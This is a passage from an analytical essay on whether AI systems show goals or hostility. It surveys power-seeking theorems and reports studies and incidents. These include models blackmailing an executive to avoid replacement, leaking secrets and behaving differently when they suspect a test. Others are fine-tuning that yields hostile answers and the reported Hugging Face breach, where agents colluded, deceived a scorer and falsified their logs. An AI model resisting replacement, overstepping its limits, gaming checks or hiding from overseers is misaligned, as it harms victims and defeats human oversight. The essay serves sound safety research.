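where the average runs over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. The fraction in front turns a total over many steps into something like a reward per step. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down gets whatever reward that state happens to carry, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there gets the better of two random numbers, and its power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, it is 3/4.

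In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, the game ends in one fixed state if a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour avoiding the ghost, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring. The same theorem shows that an agent tends not to settle in any other single state, such as the exact centre of a room. Unlike the centre of the room, shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, so it has reason to avoid entering it at all.

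Turner and colleagues note that their result covers only agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, which real trained systems rarely do. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards instead of picking them at random. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour.

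### Do the random goals do all the work?

Gallow assumes the same ignorance about a machine's goals but gets much weaker results. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires about how the whole history of the world might go. He proves that if Sia faces a single decision, any act is as likely to be better than another as to be worse. This includes acts that would protect Sia's life or increase its resources.

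His even odds are compatible with the three in four from the button example, because in that example the machine chooses among A, B and C after pressing green. If a die chose instead, the value of green would be the average of three random numbers and the value of red would be one random number, so each would be equally likely to be larger. The extra 25 percentage points come from being able to choose later. Gallow agrees that when decisions come one after another, Sia will lean towards acts that leave more choices open. He adds that this isn't the same as leaning towards survival or power, though the two may coincide in particular cases.

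He also finds that Sia is more likely to choose acts with more certain results. The expected value of an act with many possible outcomes averages many random likes and dislikes, so it is usually middling and seldom the highest. The effect can be small. In one of his examples, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. This tendency may even make Sia less likely to preserve itself, because keeping a new and disruptive machine running could make the future less certain than turning it off. Gallow concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

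Comparing acts two at a time may miss some convergence, though. People leaving a small island have different destinations, and any two of their journeys may be equally attractive, yet nearly all the journeys begin at the harbour. Similarly, most of the best plans for most goals might begin with getting more computing power, even if no single plan of that kind beats a given alternative more than half the time.

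A reader can also reject the assumption in *Instrumental Convergence?* that a machine's desires are random, which Gallow identifies as the place to object. Real developers choose goals rather than drawing them at random from every possible history of the world. They ask for more sales, more theorems or faster software, and extra resources help with nearly all of these. They also ask for things with natural limits, such as the quart of milk, and they can add rules about what the machine must not do. How dangerous the machine is then depends on which goals it ends up with, and we can't learn that by counting possible goals.

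Thorstad shows that the counting can easily give a different answer. Suppose the red button sends the machine permanently to a place he calls Dreamland instead of shutting it down. There it can choose from nine harmless pastimes, such as counting different breeds of sheep. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now reached through the red button, so if all rankings are equally likely, three in four favour red.

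If the counting argument is sound, engineers can make most machines harmless by offering them enough pastimes in Dreamland. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated machine would instead see the nine pastimes as much the same and treat Dreamland like being shut down. If so, the number of outcomes a button leads to is a poor guide to whether a machine would press it. Someone could still expect machines to stay on because the outside world offers things worth wanting and Dreamland doesn't. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals machines are likely to have, and the counting argument was meant to work without one.

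He also objects to the shuffling. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state a value of 2 or less will shut down, because it acts on the values it has, even though most ways of rearranging them would make it avoid shutdown. The rearrangements matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced one of them, and it isn't obvious that it could. A small change to how a company trains a medical assistant might make it too cautious or too chatty, but would be unlikely to swap the values it gives to a cured patient and a dead one.

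The critics are right that the theorems don't give a probability of disaster. But they haven't restored Zador and LeCun's assurance, because the button example still shows that a machine that didn't evolve can have a reason to stay on.

### Where would the goals come from?

All of this assumes that the machine has goals. Gallow asks why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails, manage someone's money and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it, just as most technology now works without wanting anything. He sets the question aside for the sake of argument, but it is close to what Brooks had in mind.

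Programmers gave Deep Blue its goal by writing instructions for scoring positions, but nobody writes a goal into a neural network that way. A network trained by reinforcement learning can learn something other than what its trainers wanted, for two reasons. The trainers may have rewarded the wrong thing, which researchers call reward misspecification. Or they may have rewarded the right thing, but the network learned a different goal that earned just as much reward during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes a simple program whose trainers rewarded it for opening chests with keys. It learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

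Brooks's remark that deep learning supplies no intent was therefore true of a program that sorts cat pictures, but it doesn't hold for every way of training a network. A system trained on long tasks scores better if it tries another route when it meets an obstacle than if it gives up. Such training produces goal pursuit in the behavioural sense, even if nobody intended it. It is less clear whether it also teaches a system to avoid being switched off. An interrupted system can't finish its task, but to learn to prevent interruptions, it would have to meet situations in training where it could do so and earn a better score as a result.

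Thorstad doubts that serious misgeneralisation will survive in more capable systems. The program with the keys was very simple, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and leaving the chests shut makes no sense. Broader training also leaves fewer situations that are entirely new. He is probably right that crude mistakes will become rarer. But his evidence is again about what models can explain. He also accepts that some misplaced goals may arise and go unnoticed, since complex systems are hard to interpret and a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

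Developers could avoid much of the problem by not building agents. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. One might translate documents and another design circuits, and none would need long-term aims. The proposal is coherent, and it shows that AI can be capable without pursuing goals, in practice as well as in theory. But customers want agents. A separate premise of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe is that once companies can afford to build powerful systems that plan and act, they will have strong incentives to do so.

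A program that recommends flights is useful, but one that books a flight, notices that the airline has cancelled it and finds another before the traveller wakes up is worth much more. With separate services, somebody still has to plan how to use them together, which is often the work people most want to hand over. METR's time horizons measure progress of this kind, because a model can't complete a task that takes people a month unless it keeps working towards the same result through many failures and surprises. If time horizons keep growing, companies will be selling systems with far more behavioural volition than a Roomba, whether or not those systems are conscious.

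Customers also want agents that stay within their instructions and stop when told to, so commercial pressure pushes towards safety as well as danger. A company that loses business whenever its agent deletes the wrong files will work hard to fix that fault. It has less reason to search for a fault that appears only when nobody is checking, and its customers are less likely to notice it.

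## Do present systems show intentions or hostility?

Researchers build situations that might bring out faults that appear only when nobody is checking, since waiting is a poor way to find them. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies jobs in a fictional office and recorded whether they acted against their employer. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* uses its title phrase for cases where a model deliberately takes a harmful action nobody asked for, because the action serves the model's goal or keeps it running.

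### Blackmail in an invented office

Each model played Alex, an AI that could read all of a company's email and send messages without approval. Its standing instructions said its main goal was to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 runs and GPT-4.1 in 80. Llama 4 Maverick never did with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after Anthropic made a small addition to it.

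Anthropic then removed one motive at a time. In one version, Alex had no assigned goal and was due to be replaced by a system with the same priorities. In another, Alex was safe from replacement, but an apparent rival company that shared Alex's goal asked it for secret blueprints.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking blueprints: conflicting goals only |
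|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |

Without a threat or a conflict as a motive, no model blackmailed anybody, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints in one of 100 runs. These motives therefore caused the behaviour. Instructions didn't reliably stop it. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, it still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs. The model pursued a goal against instructions, which is volition in the behavioural sense, at least in a fictional scenario.

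The table is poor evidence of stable goals, though. If GPT-4.1 had a stable goal of staying in service, it should have blackmailed Kyle at least occasionally when replacement was the only issue. The models' behavior also depended heavily on the operator's instructions. Anthropic tested Opus 4 with eight different goals, and the model leaked the blueprints in 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first and in 84% when its goal was individual autonomy.

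Opus 4's 86% rate with no assigned goal is harder to explain this way. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, and distrust of the set-up.

These percentages don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make its own models more likely to misbehave. It also ruled out honest alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time. It concedes that presenting the affair and the shutdown together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a detail seems to be there to be used. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such case in real use.

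A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic asked Opus 4 to first decide whether its situation was real. It wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. It wrote that it was in a test in 64.8% of the runs, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. This suggests that artificial tests could underestimate the danger. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and something else about a run could have caused the model both to write that the situation was real and to blackmail Kyle.

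### Continuing the story

Anthropic's own researchers later proposed a less sinister explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. They suggest that in the invented office, the model fell back on the text it had first learned from, treating the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually go. Many science fiction stories include a computer that fights its own shutdown.

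They tested this in several ways. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI character had a name other than Claude. They also trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

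Training Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI did nothing wrong reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. The researchers achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by using examples in which a *user* faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave advice. A deep drive to survive would presumably have been harder to train away with examples of giving advice, so the misbehaviour looks more like a habit the model learned from its training text.

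The Next Web (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the original test. This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because the test has been public since 2025 and newer models may have been trained on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used models trained before then for their experiments. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

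### Hostile answers from insecure code

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found behavior that looked more like malevolence, in work later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

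The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The hostile answers almost disappeared, so the code itself was not the cause. The examples apparently mattered because they implied an assistant that harms a trusting user without saying so.

Training a model to write code with security holes could make it hostile more broadly, because training strengthens whatever makes the examples more probable. The model could learn the narrow rule of putting holes in code, or it could shift towards a character who harms people, which also makes the holes more probable. It has already learned such characters from its original training text, which is full of villains. Researchers at OpenAI found support for this explanation inside GPT-4o. After training on bad examples, one internal feature became more active, and in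 ordinary text the same feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model give hostile answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule for one narrow task to see whether a model could learn it without bad behaviour spreading to other subjects. They found no strong run that fitted the examples equally well but behaved better on other subjects. Training also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated questions, as a general change of character would. However, the effect varied between questions, and the activity a question produced before the narrow training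 helped to predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. The bad examples therefore seem partly to have brought out tendencies the model already had.

Emergent misalignment suggests that a machine can become hostile without anyone intending it. An assistant talked about enslaving people, though nobody had asked for one that did. Training on one subject can evidently spread bad behaviour to others, just as practice at mathematics sometimes improves programming.

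But Betley's main result concerns what the model says in answer to questions. Some of its answers were hostile, such as those in favour of enslaving humans, but the model took no steps to act on them. About four in five of its answers to the same questions were unobjectionable, whereas a person who wished humanity ill would probably be more consistent. The hostile answers are weaker evidence of volition in the behavioural sense than the blackmail, where the models at least chose an action for what it would achieve, and they don't show volition in the mental sense.

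### What the ape-language studies got wrong

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that much of this field is repeating a mistake made in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers, who had brought her up like a child, recorded her most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

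The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded every session and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues examine research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals). Their first criticism is that it relies too much on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep programs out. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

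Many studies also lack a suitable comparison. Some researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, found that they did, and warned that AI might hide its abilities. But the models may simply have been following instructions. In another study, models sometimes blocked a command to shut down while they were working through a set of maths problems. Summerfield and colleagues suggest an innocent equivalent, in which a model has instructions to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. It might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. (They do accept some of the evidence. When OpenAI's o3 played chess against a powerful program, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to put down to bad play.)

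These studies also lack an agreed theory of what would count as scheming. This matters because current models act only when prompted, so the prompt is always part of the cause of their behavior. In the blackmail study, the prompt left few ways of reaching the goal other than blackmail.

Finally, they object to words such as "knows", "wants" and "pretends". Because models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, one paper concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. By that reasoning, a program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones would know whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

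This complaint rests on the role-play reading, which holds that a language model can take on any number of characters and has no single one of its own. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an accomplished actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. They don't rule out scheming, and they ask for better methods because they take the danger seriously.

The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal doesn't apply to Anthropic's blackmail study, which covered 16 models, with 100 runs for each version and a control without the motives. The objection that the stories were contrived is harder to answer, and in a later explanation Anthropic came close to accepting that the models were role-playing.

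But role-play isn't necessarily harmless. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who developed this way of describing language models, warned in 2023 that a model playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who has one. A model with a real email account would send its threat to a real executive. Critics could still reply in 2025 that nobody had seen this happen outside a fictional scenario.

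### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents hacked into a real company. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data called a flag. The agents were told that any other approach would fail, but the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

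OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached private data on its systems. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

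The agents had no need to attack anybody. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI was running no such check, so they could have had full marks by handing the flags in. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues. ("Expected" and "hoped" describe what the agents wrote and did, and leave open whether they felt anything.)

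METR had AI systems label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Orders from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
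| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. A month before METR's report, Fortune (2026) said that the models were looking for answers to the test, but this now seems to have been the less common aim.

The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR found no case in which one concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of it. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would manipulate a person. Such objections rarely had much effect. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. Between three and six considered telling a human what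 was happening, but none tried to.

This is strong evidence of volition in the behavioural sense. The agents worked towards one result for days, divided the work, tried new methods when old ones failed, and broke explicit instructions. Honest work could not pass the impossible tasks, so those tasks also separated the goal of helping from the goal of getting good marks, and the agents pursued good marks. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

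The incident also bears on instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in computers or passwords, which would be useful for almost any goal. But some gave up their own chances for the group by volunteering for experiments likely to crash them or make them fail. One decided "Sacrifice rational" while it still had a large budget left. Bostrom's list would lead us to expect interest in resources more than self-sacrifice, unless the goal belonged to the group rather than the single run.

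### Which objections does the attack answer?

The complaint about contrived stories mostly doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The victim was real, and nobody had written a scenario that left attacking it as the only option. The conditions were still unusual, since OpenAI had asked for hacking, reduced the safeguards and unknowingly set impossible tasks. An agent that books flights doesn't work under such conditions, although it may well be given other tasks that it can't complete honestly.

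The behaviour also occurred more than once. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI traced it back to May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, and that agents got into other outside systems. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also disclosed incidents in which agents overstepped their limits, and METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

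METR also gave counts where earlier reports had given anecdotes, but its numbers are less reliable than they look. It had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records, so it left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR caught Sol making errors, and in one case Sol's summary did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. The 700 attackers also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all were copies of one model and they were reading each other's messages.

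Nobody has yet run the control experiment that Summerfield and colleagues would want. OpenAI could run similar agents on a sealed copy of the test, giving some of them only solvable tasks and others no means of communicating. If the agents with solvable tasks hardly ever cheated, the impossible tasks would explain most of the cheating. The experiment would need a different model, because OpenAI has deactivated the main one and closed it to researchers.

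The objection that the agents were only following instructions still partly holds. The agents disobeyed OpenAI, but a quarter of METR's sample were acting on assignments from other agents or on a division of labour. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to cooperate with each other in some settings, so they may have treated messages on the board as legitimate orders. METR did not investigate this or how the behaviour arose in training, so it is unclear whether the agents had a stable goal of passing tests that would show up in quite different work, or whether this test and this message board together produced that goal.

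Role-play can't be ruled out as a cause. When agents discovered the board, one wrote "OH MY GOD!", which is what a character in a thriller might say. But the comparison with an actor is no longer very reassuring, because even if the agents were playing a role, they were intruding on someone else's systems. The remedy depends on the cause. If agents cheat because they are continuing a familiar story, better stories may help, as they did with Claude. If they cheat because training has rewarded them for passing by any means, developers will have to change the rewards.

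### Did the agents mean any harm?

METR found a lot of deception, but little of it was aimed at people. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead humans were bland, false descriptions that agents attached to malicious files at Hugging Face. METR can't rule out worse cases that its searches missed.

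One of the investigators called the episode "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That description does not imply any ill will. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Malevolence in the ordinary sense would require both hostility and a plan. Betley's model produced hostile words with no plan behind them, and OpenAI's agents carried out an elaborate plan but showed no sign of hostility. Malevolence should also lead to damage that brings the attacker no benefit. At Hugging Face, at least one agent noticed that a stolen key would let it do such damage by restarting or deleting machines the company was using. It wrote that doing so would pose huge ethical risks and, as far as METR could tell, left the machines alone, but it kept using the credentials it had stolen.
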